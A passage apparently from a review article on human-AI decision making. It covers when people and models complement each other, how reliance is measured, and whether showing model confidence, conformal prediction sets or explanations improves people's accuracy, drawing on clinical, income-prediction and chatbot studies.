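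Perfect trust calibration doesn't remove this condition. The first doctor might know exactly how reliable the model is on such photographs, but without any other information the best course is to accept all 40 answers, which gives 24 correct, the same as the model alone. To do better, the doctor needs relevant information that the model lacks. Perhaps ten of the photographs show a medical condition the doctor has often treated, and on those the doctor would be right nine times and the model five. By deciding those ten and accepting the model's answers on the other 30, the doctor gets 9 + 19 = 28 right, even though their own accuracy over all 40 is still 55%.

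Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive the general condition for complementarity. For a question with two possible answers, and a person who never abandons an answer that the model shares, it follows from

$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{team}} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{model}} + g - \ell.$$

Here $g$ is the share of cases in which the person overrides a wrong answer with a right one, and $\ell$ is the share in which they override a right answer with a wrong one. In the example, the doctor might disagree with the model on six of the ten familiar photographs and be right on five, which gives 24 + 5 − 1 = 28. If the model is more accurate overall than the person, the team beats both exactly when $g$ is larger than $\ell$. If the person is more accurate, the advice they accept has to correct more of their mistakes than it introduces.

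Campagner and colleagues applied the condition to seven clinical studies, in five of which the model's advice was simulated. The doctors gave an answer, saw the advice and then gave a final answer. In three studies, doctors with the advice were more accurate than either doctors alone or the model. In the other four, the model was more accurate than doctors alone, and the doctors' overrides were wrong more often than right. Radiologists reading knee scans, for example, overrode the model 440 times and were right 202 times.

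Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong model discourages people from correcting it. Their own counts suggest instead that the doctors were mostly willing to disagree with the model but rejected too much good advice. In those four studies, when a doctor's first answer was right and the model's was wrong, the doctor kept it 85% to 91% of the time. When the doctor's first answer was wrong and the model's was right, the doctor still kept it 59% to 84% of the time.

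Two experiments with language models show how much it matters which cases a model hands over to people. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had a Google DeepMind model check the facts in AI-written sentences. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini questions that tested knowledge, reading of long texts and detection of deception. Both teams recruited members of the public and generally took the majority answer of several people.

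| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Low-confidence cases | 280 | 122 |
| Model right on these | 60.5% | 37.7% |
| People right on these | 71.3% | 28.4% |
| All cases, model alone | 87.7% | 68.9% |
| All cases, with the best handover rule | 89.3% | 69.3% |

The handover in the first experiment produced about 30 more correct answers among 1,918 sentences. In the second, the model was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect rule could have added at most 8.9 percentage points. The actual gain was 0.4 points, too small for the study to distinguish from chance. The model's confidence was a poor guide to which questions people would answer better than the model. On the deception questions it had an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than chance, although people and the model tended to make different mistakes on two of the three deception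 sets. Specialists might have added more than the public did, but they would probably have less to add with newer models.

### Measuring reliance

Researchers can't tell whether people help just by recording how often those people follow the model. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for the usual measures. This example applies them to two doctors who each read 100 photographs with two possible diagnoses. Each doctor initially disagrees with the model on 30 photographs, and the model is right on 20 of those.

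| Measure | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that agree with the model | 85% | 85% |
| Switched to the model's answer after disagreeing | 15 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Accepted the model's answer when it was right | 10 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Kept their own answer when the model was wrong | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Right final answers among the 30 | 15 | 23 |

The two doctors have the same agreement and switching rates, but accepting every answer from the model would have given 20 right out of 30. Doctor A did worse than that and Doctor B did better. Only the separate rates for right and wrong advice show this difference. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports the complements of those rates, which are underreliance (50% for Doctor A and 30% for Doctor B) and overreliance (50% and 10%). Some studies of explanations use a similar measure called false trust. These rates leave out photographs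 on which the doctor and the model start with the same wrong answer, even though the model's agreement may discourage the doctor from looking again.

A questionnaire about trust can't replace these counts. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* points out that people may trust a system because it tends to agree with them, or distrust it and have to rely on it anyway. The review found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance from behaviour, and 20 of them used novices, so there is little evidence about experts.

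Researchers sometimes count reliance as appropriate if people follow the model more often when its confidence is high. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) warn in *Are You Really Sure?* that confidence may not match correctness. In several experiments, including those of Zhang and colleagues, reliance improved on this measure but people's decisions did not.

### Percentages, frequencies and words

A percentage is compact, and a user can compare it directly with a threshold, but a patient might take "80%" to mean that the disease affects most of the retina. A frequency, such as "of 100 photographs with this score, 80 showed disease", takes longer to read but makes clear that the number refers to photographs. Words are quick to read, but readers interpret them differently, as with the climate report's "very likely".

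The Winton Centre's *Communicating uncertainty* describes experiments in which British participants read statements about subjects such as unemployment and the number of tigers in India. Adding a numerical range had almost no effect on their trust in the figures, but saying only that there might be uncertainty could lower it. Developers therefore have little reason to fear that showing a range will lose users' trust. However, the experiments tested published statistics, not a model's answers to individual questions.

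Some displays combine a word with a number, such as "low (65%)" in one version of Jain and colleagues' interface. The word helps users who have no threshold in mind, but it builds in the developer's view of what counts as low. The two clinics in the earlier example would each need to set their own labels, because a confidence of 90% is high enough for the clinic whose checks cost 20 units and too low for the one whose checks cost 5.

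### Answering before or after the model

If doctors answer before they see the model's output, the output can't influence their first judgement. Their answers also show where they disagree with the model, which is the information the complementarity condition requires. But every case takes longer, and doctors may become attached to their first answer. All seven studies that Campagner and colleagues examined used this order, which may be one reason the doctors rejected so much correct advice. The studies had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so they can't show whether the order had this effect.

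In the review of 22 studies, 20 asked participants for an answer before showing the advice, and four showed the advice alongside the task (some did both). Many commercial products show the output immediately, so these experiments may underestimate how often users of such products accept a wrong answer without forming a view of their own.

Asking people to answer first also lets designers address people's self-confidence. An overconfident doctor may dismiss good advice even when the model's confidence is perfectly calibrated. Ma and colleagues tried three methods: asking people to consider why they might be wrong, asking them to treat each answer as a bet, and giving them feedback on their past calibration. The first and third brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy, although people found the first more demanding. In a later experiment, they found that calibrating people's self-confidence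 reduced underreliance and improved decisions but did not reduce overreliance. Cau and Spano (2025) also conclude in *Beyond Awareness* that designers need to address self-confidence and should adapt systems to users' psychological traits.

### What people infer when the display is silent

If an interface shows a confidence number for every patient, a doctor who has seen hundreds of high ones may stop looking. Showing the number only when it is low draws attention to the doubtful cases. But people also draw conclusions about confidence when no number is shown.

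Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, report seven preregistered experiments on how people judge the confidence of humans and artificial agents. In the first, 113 people watched an agent choose which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern, then rated how confident it had seemed on a scale from 0 to 100. The agent appeared as either a robot or another person, with the same accuracy and range of response times. The robot's average rating was 54 and the person's was 46. Participants also rated faster answers as more confident.

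The gap remained when the researchers removed the pictures and called the agent a "computer algorithm" (57 against 48). It was smaller for questions about which of two countries had more people (63 against 59), and there was no overall difference when the agents identified emotions in faces. In another experiment, participants made their own choices and could change them after receiving advice. They switched more often when the advice came from an algorithm than when it came from a person, although the two were equally accurate.

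People's beliefs about an algorithm's accuracy explain part of the effect. In the last experiment, participants first watched one algorithm that was right 79% of the time and another that was right 54% of the time. Both were then right 65% of the time, but participants still rated the first as slightly more confident (59 against 55). Colombatto and Fleming suggest telling users how accurate a system is overall, and warning them when a fast answer might make the system seem more confident than it is.

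They did not test either remedy. Their agents never stated any confidence, so it is unclear how far a displayed number would replace the impression people form themselves. Speed may also affect people differently in conversation. NYU's *Why Faster AI Isn't Always Better* describes research in which brief delays made a chatbot's answers seem more thoughtful and useful. A developer who adds a delay for that reason could make a bad answer more persuasive.

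### Making checks cheap

Lowering the cost of a check can help even if the model and its confidence stay the same. In the earlier example, an undetected mistake cost 100 units and a check cost 5, so the clinic accepted an output unchecked when the model's confidence was 96%, and lost 4 units on average. If a better interface cuts the cost of a check to 1 unit, the clinic should check that output and lose only 1. The threshold for accepting an output unchecked rises from 95% to 99%.

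Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of assistance with none. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, only a list of search results with selected quotations, shown without the model's verdict, significantly improved individual accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. With this list, people improved from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences where the model's hidden verdict was right, and did no worse where it was wrong. Showing the model's reasoning and verdict helped more when the verdict was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided people when it was wrong.

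When the team combined majority votes from people who had seen the evidence with the model's high-confidence answers, accuracy over the whole set was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for the original handover to unaided people. Some of this gain may have come from practice, because the assisted round came later and drew on the same pool of participants.

Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. This raised people's accuracy on the low-confidence questions from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. The method worked best when it made checking easier, for example by giving people a specific claim to look for in a long text. On tedious questions, people tended to rely on a suggestion instead of checking it. They also favoured the first suggestion, even when the second was right.

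Xu and colleagues also tested a method of dividing each question into parts and asking people only about the parts on which the model had low confidence. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts but didn't improve on deception. Given a conversation about gardening in which an AI system might have been deceiving the user, the model produced subtasks about gardening and none about whether the system was behaving suspiciously, which the person had to decide.

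### Building a prediction set together

Hullman and colleagues' proposal to base an estimate on both the model's prediction and the person's requires a way to combine the two. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, extend conformal prediction to do this. The doctor lists the plausible diagnoses, and the model removes some and adds others:

1. Collect held-out cases with known answers, and separate those in which the doctor's list contained the right diagnosis from those in which it did not.
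2. Using the first group, set a low threshold for keeping a diagnosis that the doctor listed, so that the model rarely removes the right one.
3. Using the second group, set another threshold for adding a diagnosis that the doctor left out, so that the model recovers a chosen share of the missed ones.
4. For a new patient, apply the first threshold to the diagnoses on the doctor's list and the second to all the others.

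For instance, a doctor might list "healthy" and "retinopathy" for a patient, while the model gives probabilities of 1% for healthy, 34% for retinopathy and 65% for macular degeneration. If the threshold is 5% for keeping a diagnosis the doctor listed and 60% for adding one the doctor left out, the final set is retinopathy and macular degeneration.

If the doctor's list contains the right diagnosis with probability $r$, the final set contains it with a probability of at least

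$$r(1-\varepsilon) + (1-r)(1-\delta),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest share of the doctor's right diagnoses that the model may remove, and $\delta$ is the largest share of missed diagnoses that it may fail to add. As with ordinary conformal prediction, this holds on average and only if new cases resemble the held-out ones.

In one test on medical records, $r$ was 0.87, $\varepsilon$ was 0.02 and $\delta$ was 0.45, which gives a minimum of about 92%. With GPT-5 as the model, the combined sets contained the right diagnosis 93% of the time and averaged 1.65 diagnoses. The original lists averaged 1.95, as did the sets from GPT-5 alone that reached 93%. With the weaker GPT-4o, the combined sets also reached 93% but averaged 3.14 diagnoses.

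That test used synthetic patient records, and a rule-based diagnostic program, rather than a doctor, produced the "doctor's" lists. A second test, on crime rates, simulated the human estimates by adding noise to the true values. A third, on image recognition, used labels from real people but pooled several people's answers for each image. Noorani and colleagues did not examine whether anyone makes better decisions with the combined sets.

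A clinic would also need many held-out cases. If the doctors' lists miss the true diagnosis in 13% of cases, only about 13 of every 100 cases can be used to set the second threshold. Doctors may also change their lists once they see what the model does with them. A second version of the method adjusts the thresholds after each patient if the clinic learns the true diagnosis.

### What an interface can't repair

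People who put calibration first object that no interface can make up for a bad estimate. If confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, as on the deception questions, changing its wording or timing won't help anyone find the mistakes. With Mardhani's retinopathy classifier, a warning on the least certain images would have left most of the missed patients unflagged. A bad estimate can also do harm. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, found that poorly calibrated low confidence led people to reject even accurate advice.

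The objection is right about displays and handover rules that depend on confidence. The handover in Jain and colleagues' experiment worked partly because the model's confidence was fairly well calibrated. Other designs depend less on calibration. A doctor who answers before seeing the model's answer can notice a disagreement with a model that is confidently wrong, and quotations from a source can expose a mistake whatever the model's confidence. But these designs require someone to look at every case, including those a reliable confidence estimate would have let them skip.

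Starting with the decision also requires measuring how accurate people are. A clinic can't know whether its doctors are right on 55% or 75% of the model's low-confidence cases until it has tested them on a sample with known answers, and their accuracy can change. When Jain and colleagues repeated their experiment with more practised participants, unaided individual accuracy on the whole set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. The search results and quotations no longer helped on the low-confidence sentences, and showing the model's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made people less accurate than they were without help.

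## Whether showing confidence improves people's decisions

The four views imply different results when an interface shows a model's confidence. If calibration matters most, a well-calibrated confidence score should be enough to improve decisions, because people can weigh it against how bad a mistake would be. If confidence and explanation belong together, the score should help more with a reason than alone. If the best estimate lies inside the model, people who read only its ordinary text should misjudge its answers, and text that reflects the internal estimate should correct those misjudgments. If design has to start from the decision, even a perfect score should make no difference to accuracy unless people have a better option than accepting a doubtful answer.

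Testing these predictions requires separate measures of trust (what people believe about the system), reliance (whether they follow it) and accuracy (how often their final decisions are right), because a display can change one without changing the others.

### Two experiments on predicting income

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people recruited online to predict whether individuals in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each individual, such as age, occupation and marital status, and the share of people with each characteristic who earned more than that amount. After 20 practice cases, they did 40 more, gaining 5 cents for each right answer and losing 2 cents for each wrong one. In each case they made their own prediction, saw some information about the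 model's prediction, and then chose which of the two to submit.

The researchers varied three things, which gave eight groups of nine people. Half the participants saw the model's confidence, worded as the number of times out of ten that it was right about similar people. Half saw the model's prediction, while the others had to decide whether to hand the case over to the model without knowing its prediction. Half worked with a model that had no access to marital status, and the researchers told them so.

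Each participant saw equal numbers of cases from five bands of model confidence between 50% and 100%. Low-confidence cases were therefore much more common than usual, and the model was right on 75% of the cases shown, compared with 84% of an ordinary sample. Its confidence was well calibrated.

Showing confidence changed reliance as the researchers had hoped. People who saw the model's confidence switched to the model much more often when its confidence was above 80%, while people who didn't see it switched about equally often at high and low confidence. This difference was very unlikely to be due to chance (F(4,256) = 15.8, p < 0.001). The same happened when the prediction was hidden, so people were willing to let the model decide a case based on its confidence alone.

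Final accuracy did not improve. Participants were right 65% of the time by themselves, and they were less accurate than the model in every confidence band, including the lowest. Since each case had only two possible answers, the model was right more often than the participant when they disagreed, even when its confidence was low. The confidence score correctly identified which answers to doubt, but replacing those answers with their own would not have made participants more accurate. They switched to the model's answer more often in the high bands, but they had rarely disagreed with it there.

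This fits the complementarity condition, which requires people to correct more of the model's mistakes than they introduce. Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage by hiding marital status from the model. But the model lost only one percentage point of accuracy without it, so knowing it gave participants very little advantage.

The experiment could also have missed a modest benefit, because it compared just 36 people who saw confidence with 36 who did not. In a later study with a similar task, individual scores over 40 cases had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. With that much variation, the difference between two groups of 36 would have a standard error of about 2 points, so the experiment would usually miss a real gain of 3 points.

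The second experiment replaced the model's confidence with a bar chart explaining its prediction. The chart used Shapley values to show how much each fact had pushed the model towards a higher or lower income. In principle it also conveys confidence, because the bars in each direction nearly cancel out when the model is unsure. But people who saw the chart switched to the model's prediction about equally often at all levels of confidence, as did people who saw only the prediction. Their final accuracy was also no better than that of the prediction-only group.

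People often cite Zhang and colleagues' result as evidence that explanations don't help users decide when to trust a model, but only nine people saw the explanation chart. They were compared with two groups of nine from the first experiment, so participants weren't randomly assigned to see an explanation. With groups that small, the experiment would probably have missed even an 8-point change in accuracy. The experiment does show that this chart affected reliance less than a plain confidence score did. The researchers suspect that participants checked whether the longest bars looked sensible instead of adding them up. Marital status, a sensible reason to predict a high income, had a long bar whether or not the model was sure.

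### Overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases

In *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), 272 participants did a similar task, predicting whether Californians earned more than $80,000. People without help were right on 78% of the 40 cases, almost as often as the model, which was right on 80%.

One group of participants saw the model's prediction and overall accuracy. Another saw the prediction and the model's confidence in it. A third saw the model's overall accuracy and how often it had been right about similar people. To calculate this last figure, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict whether the model would be right or wrong. The tree sorted people into subgroups, and the interface showed the model's accuracy for the relevant subgroup.

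| What participants saw | Right answers |
|---|---|
| No model | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

The last two groups did significantly better than people without a model, but the first two groups with a model did not. Overall accuracy added little, presumably because "right 80% of the time" is the same for every case and can't help anyone choose which answers to doubt.

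The display is better tested against people who saw only the prediction. The comparison with people who had no model includes the benefit of the prediction itself, and Behzad and colleagues recruited that group separately. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, those who saw confidence scored 3.5 points higher and those who saw accuracy on similar people scored 2.5 points higher. The standard error of each difference is about 1.7 points, so the first result is borderline statistically significant and the second could easily be chance. The study gives some support to showing information about the particular case, but it doesn't establish that showing accuracy on similar people works better than showing overall accuracy, as the gap between those two groups was 1.9 points.

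The reliance results show where the gain came from. The model was wrong on eight of the 40 cases. The researchers had picked these eight so that its confidence was suitably low on four and misleadingly high on the other four. The next table compares the odds that a participant followed the model with the odds for people who saw only its prediction. A figure of 2 means the odds were twice as high.

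| Information added to the prediction | Model right | Model wrong, low confidence | Model wrong, high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Confidence | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Accuracy on similar people | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

Showing confidence made people more willing to accept right answers and more careful with wrong answers flagged as uncertain, but also more willing to accept wrong answers that weren't flagged. The two effects on wrong answers roughly cancelled out across all eight, so overreliance hardly changed. Accuracy improved mainly because people were less likely to reject right answers (underreliance).

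A later article on the same study, *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026), recommends that doctors use a model's accuracy on similar cases and describes this information as especially valuable when the model is wrong but confident. The original figures don't support that description. When the model was wrong but confident, people who saw its accuracy on similar cases were more likely to follow it than people who saw only its prediction. They were less likely to follow it than people who saw a confidence score, but that difference was not statistically significant.

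The two kinds of information may also be less distinct than they sound. Zhang and colleagues worded their confidence message as accuracy on similar people, although the number came from the model's own probability. A user can't tell from the wording how the developer calculated it. The more important question is which number better separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones. The decision tree was only moderately good at this, classifying 66% of cases correctly in a test where guessing would have given 50%.

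### Misleading signals

Fregosi and colleagues examined what happens when confidence labels are misleading. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and then advice from a simulated AI system, which was right on ten of them. Each piece of advice was labelled as high, medium or low confidence. On eight puzzles, the system gave a right answer with high confidence or a wrong one with low confidence, and people's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice. Accuracy rose by only 2 points on the seven puzzles where a wrong answer was labelled high confidence or a right one low confidence. The other five puzzles had medium-confidence labels.

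The paper calls the two kinds of label calibrated and miscalibrated, but even a perfectly calibrated model is sometimes confident and wrong. The experiment compared cases in which confidence was high for right answers and low for wrong ones with cases in which this was reversed. That is closer to a test of discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The experiment is good evidence that people follow confidence labels even when the labels mislead them. But every participant saw labels, so it can't show whether people would have done better or worse without them. Each puzzle also had the same label for everyone, so some of the difference in results may have come from the puzzles.

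Highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer can cause a similar trade-off. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested several ways of discouraging overreliance on language models, with about 100 people in each group. Participants answered a question from a law-school admission test and a numerical estimation question, first alone and then with a model's help. According to the summary in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), highlighting uncertain text reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

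Two experiments from 2024 tested how people use conformal prediction sets, which get longer when the model is less sure. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, by Cresswell and colleagues, reports a preregistered randomised trial in which people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-length lists with the same coverage. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, which Hullman co-wrote, compared conformal sets with the model's single best answer and with a fixed-length list of its top answers. Conformal sets did no better than these alternatives on easy images, and sometimes did worse, but they had some advantage on images unlike the training data, especially when the sets were small.

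These results are compatible because the experiments compared the sets with different alternatives. A set of varying length can be more useful than a set of fixed length and still be less useful than a single answer that is nearly always right. A set also helps people in a way that a percentage doesn't, because someone who could never have named the right answer may recognise it in a list of three.

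### What people infer from a language model's text

A chatbot usually displays no confidence score, so users judge its answers by how they are written. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well this works for answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, which much stronger models have since replaced. In the study, 301 people each read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

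The models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. For the estimates of people who read the models' ordinary explanations, the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than guessing. People also tended to overestimate how reliable the answers were. The choice of questions may explain some of this overestimation, because the researchers included many on which the models were unsure. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered only about half correctly, and people used to a more reliable chatbot would have had no reason to expect that.

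In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the models' explanations and had each one begin with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. People's estimates closely followed the stated confidence. Longer explanations also raised their estimates but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues then asked what would happen if the wording matched the model's token probabilities. They kept only the responses in which the wording happened to match, and did not run a new experiment. People's estimates for these responses were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which supports the idea that a model's text should reflect its own estimate. The result doesn't show that developers need to look at activations, since token probabilities were enough.

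Participants' decisions again did not improve, even though their beliefs did. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also answered for themselves after reading the model's answer. They were right 51% of the time with GPT-3.5 and 45% with PaLM 2, close to the models' own 52% and 47%. When they rejected a model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, but the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not raise their accuracy. Participants could tell that an answer about physics or law was doubtful, but most of them didn't know the right one. They also couldn't look it up, though many users of a real chatbot could.

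Warren and colleagues tested newer displays in a much larger study of 5,151 American adults who used generative AI. Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot's right or wrong answer to a question about caring for a houseplant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some screenshots showed high or low confidence as a label, a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a phrase accompanying a list of sources. Others showed only the sources or nothing extra.

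Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5, averaging 3.77 when the indicator showed high confidence and 3.62 when it showed low confidence. Ratings of right and wrong answers differed by the same amount, so the indicator affected people's impressions about as much as whether the answer was correct. Both effects were small. The various indicators also differed little from one another and often did no better than having no indicator.

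The researchers then revealed whether the answer was right. Trust rose for right answers and fell sharply for wrong ones, and the type of indicator no longer made a detectable difference. This doesn't count heavily against confidence displays, because they are useful while the user doesn't yet know whether the answer is right and have little reason to matter afterwards. A more serious limitation is that high and low confidence appeared equally often on right and wrong answers, so the indicators couldn't have helped anyone make better judgements. Participants also had no decision to make.

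Overall, trust fell further among people who had seen high confidence than among those who had seen low confidence. Warren and colleagues suggest that developers may therefore prefer cautious confidence indicators. Such indicators might protect a chatbot's reputation, but in the logic puzzles, people tended to reject right answers that came with low confidence.

The same team's interviews with eight users, all under 30, suggest another reason for the weak effects. Some thought a percentage was the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so they didn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. The sample can't show how common each interpretation is, but two of these users could see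 the same well-calibrated 85% and make opposite decisions about whether to check the answer.

### Professionals and forecasts

Most participants in these experiments had no special knowledge of the task. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) instead tested 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom planned nurses' shifts as part of their job. A prototype predicted how much care patients would need over the next 30 days and how many staff would be absent. One version showed each forecast as a line, another added a shaded band for the 95% range, and a third also showed last month's forecasts next to what had actually happened.

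| Version | Confidence in own decisions (1 to 7) | Finding days that needed action (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 5.00 | 0.96 |
| With uncertainty bands | 3.94 | 0.94 |
| With bands and past forecasts | 4.44 | 0.94 |

The F1 score in the last column combines the share of the right days that a person found with the share of their chosen days that were right. A perfect score is 1. The bands significantly lowered people's confidence in their decisions but did not significantly change how well they read the forecasts.

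Lower confidence may be appropriate, because someone who sees an exact forecast for a day three weeks away may be too sure of it, and an accurate range should make them less sure. But people in this study often misread the bands. They scored only 0.38 when asked to pick the days on which the care forecast was most certain, and 0.31 when asked to pick the days on which the absence forecast was least certain. Many had evidently noticed that the forecast was uncertain without seeing which days were more uncertain than others, which doesn't help a planner decide which shifts need a reserve nurse.

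Seeing past forecasts may have helped a little. People found more of the days with the least certain absence forecasts when they could see past ones, but did no better on the care forecasts. Everyone used this version last, so practice could explain the improvement. The researchers also drew the bands by hand to suit the questions, and the main tasks involved reading a chart rather than planning a rota. The study gives reason for caution about showing uncertainty to busy professionals in this way, but it can't show how the bands would affect actual staffing.

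Other displays have worked better. Rollwagen and colleagues cite a study of skin-cancer screening by Cao and colleagues, in which stating uncertainty as a frequency helped people adjust how much they relied on the model. They also cite Prabhudesai and colleagues, who watched 17 people estimate house prices with a model's help. Those who saw the model's uncertainty thought more carefully and relied less on the model.

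### What would settle the question

There is fairly strong evidence that showing confidence affects how much people rely on a model. In several experiments with different tasks, people followed a model more when it appeared confident. This supports the view that calibration comes first in one respect, because a wrong number can do harm if people act on it. The evidence that showing confidence makes decisions more accurate is weaker, and the results varied with what people knew. Accuracy rose in the income study where people were nearly as good as the model. It did not rise in the income study where they were ten points worse, or on the multiple-choice questions that few participants could answer. The decision-first view predicts this pattern, but the studies differed in many other ways, so people's knowledge may not explain the different results.

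A better experiment would vary calibration, discrimination and people's own knowledge separately. It could borrow from earlier designs. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and HHAI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus and colleagues showed or hid confidence for image classifiers at three levels of accuracy, including one well below people's own and one similar to it. This varies the model's accuracy relative to the person's, but not whether the person knows things the model doesn't. In *Who Should I Trust* (2023), 300 participants made 20 decisions alone before working with a model on 20 more, which provides a record of each person's unaided performance.

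Suppose that participants judge 40 cases and the model is right on 28 of them. The researchers could choose the cases and the displayed numbers to create four conditions:

| Display | More confident 20 cases | Less confident 20 cases | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, better discrimination | shows 90%, 18 right | shows 50%, 10 right | 0 | 0.74 |
| Overconfident, better discrimination | shows 98%, 18 right | shows 70%, 10 right | 0.14 | 0.74 |
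| Calibrated, worse discrimination | shows 75%, 15 right | shows 65%, 13 right | 0 | 0.56 |
| Overconfident, worse discrimination | shows 89%, 15 right | shows 79%, 13 right | 0.14 | 0.56 |

Half the participants would also receive a useful clue that the model lacks. Suppose that, in the 20 cases where the model is less confident, people working alone can get 13 right with the clue and nine without it.

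The results would depend on how people read the display. Some might compare the number with their own chance of being right, which is 65% with the clue. They would override the model when it shows 50% and get 18 + 13 = 31 cases right. If the overconfident display shows 70% for the same cases, they would accept the model's answers and get 28 right, so calibration matters for these people. Others might override whichever answers have the lower number. With the clue, they would get 31 right under both of the first two displays, so only discrimination matters for them. Without the clue, they would get 18 + 9 = 27 right, one fewer than if they had accepted every answer.

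The experiment would need two more groups at each level of knowledge, one that sees predictions without confidence and one that works alone, making 12 groups in total. If scores vary as much as they did for Behzad and colleagues, each group would need about 140 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between any two groups. The total is about 1,700 people, a third of the number that Warren and colleagues recruited for their study using screenshots.

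## Whether explanations help people catch errors or only persuade them

A doctor who sees a low confidence score knows the answer is doubtful, but may not know what is wrong with it. An explanation might help by revealing a faulty step or a claim that doesn't fit the patient. If so, people who see explanations should reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. Alternatively, an explanation might make any answer sound better, in which case people should accept more right answers and more wrong ones.

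Explanations that persuade people to accept more answers can be beneficial overall, even if they don't help people catch errors. Suppose a model gives a clinic 100 answers, 90 of them right, and explanations make doctors 10 percentage points more likely to accept any answer unchecked. On average, the doctors accept nine more right answers and one more wrong one. If a check costs 5 units and accepting a wrong answer costs 100, skipping ten checks saves 50 units, and the clinic loses 50 overall. If a check costs 20 units, skipping ten saves 200, and the clinic gains 100 overall. In both cases the doctors are no better at telling which answers to doubt, so experiments have to measure acceptance of right and wrong answers separately.

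Early experiments gave little support to the idea that explanations help people catch a model's errors. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to agree with a model whether or not it was right, according to the summary in Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. In 2020, Alufaisan and colleagues found that seeing a model's prediction tended to improve people's decisions, but they found no conclusive evidence that adding an explanation made a difference. Zhang and colleagues' chart of feature importance didn't help people decide when to follow the model either.

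Language models usually explain their answers in fluent prose without being asked, which changes the question of whether explanations help people catch errors. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions and answers from a fictional chatbot. They varied whether the answer was right, whether it included supporting details, and whether it linked to sources. Supporting details made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, which is consistent with the persuasion hypothesis. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers less than supporting details did, but reduced reliance on wrong ones.

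People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation. This is evidence that people read explanations and can find faults in them. However, only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. Kim and colleagues used contradictions that the chatbots happened to produce, so those three questions may have differed from the other nine in other ways.

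### Five ways to present an exam answer

Palod and colleagues compared several kinds of explanation when people could not easily check the answer themselves. They gave each of 125 high-school graduates eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The model DeepSeek R1 had answered four of the eight correctly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

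The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups of 25. The first saw only the answer. The second also saw the model's reasoning trace, the long text it generated before answering. The third saw a summary of the trace, which is closer to what commercial chatbots display. The last two groups saw explanations that a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote after the first model had answered. The fourth group read an argument that the answer was right, and the fifth read arguments for and against it.

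The main measure was false trust, the share of the answers people judged to be right that were actually wrong:

$$\text{false trust} = \frac{\text{wrong answers judged right}}{\text{all answers judged right}}$$

If a person accepts ten answers and four of them are wrong, their false trust is 40%. Overreliance is the share of all wrong answers that the person accepts.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgements |
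|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.1% |
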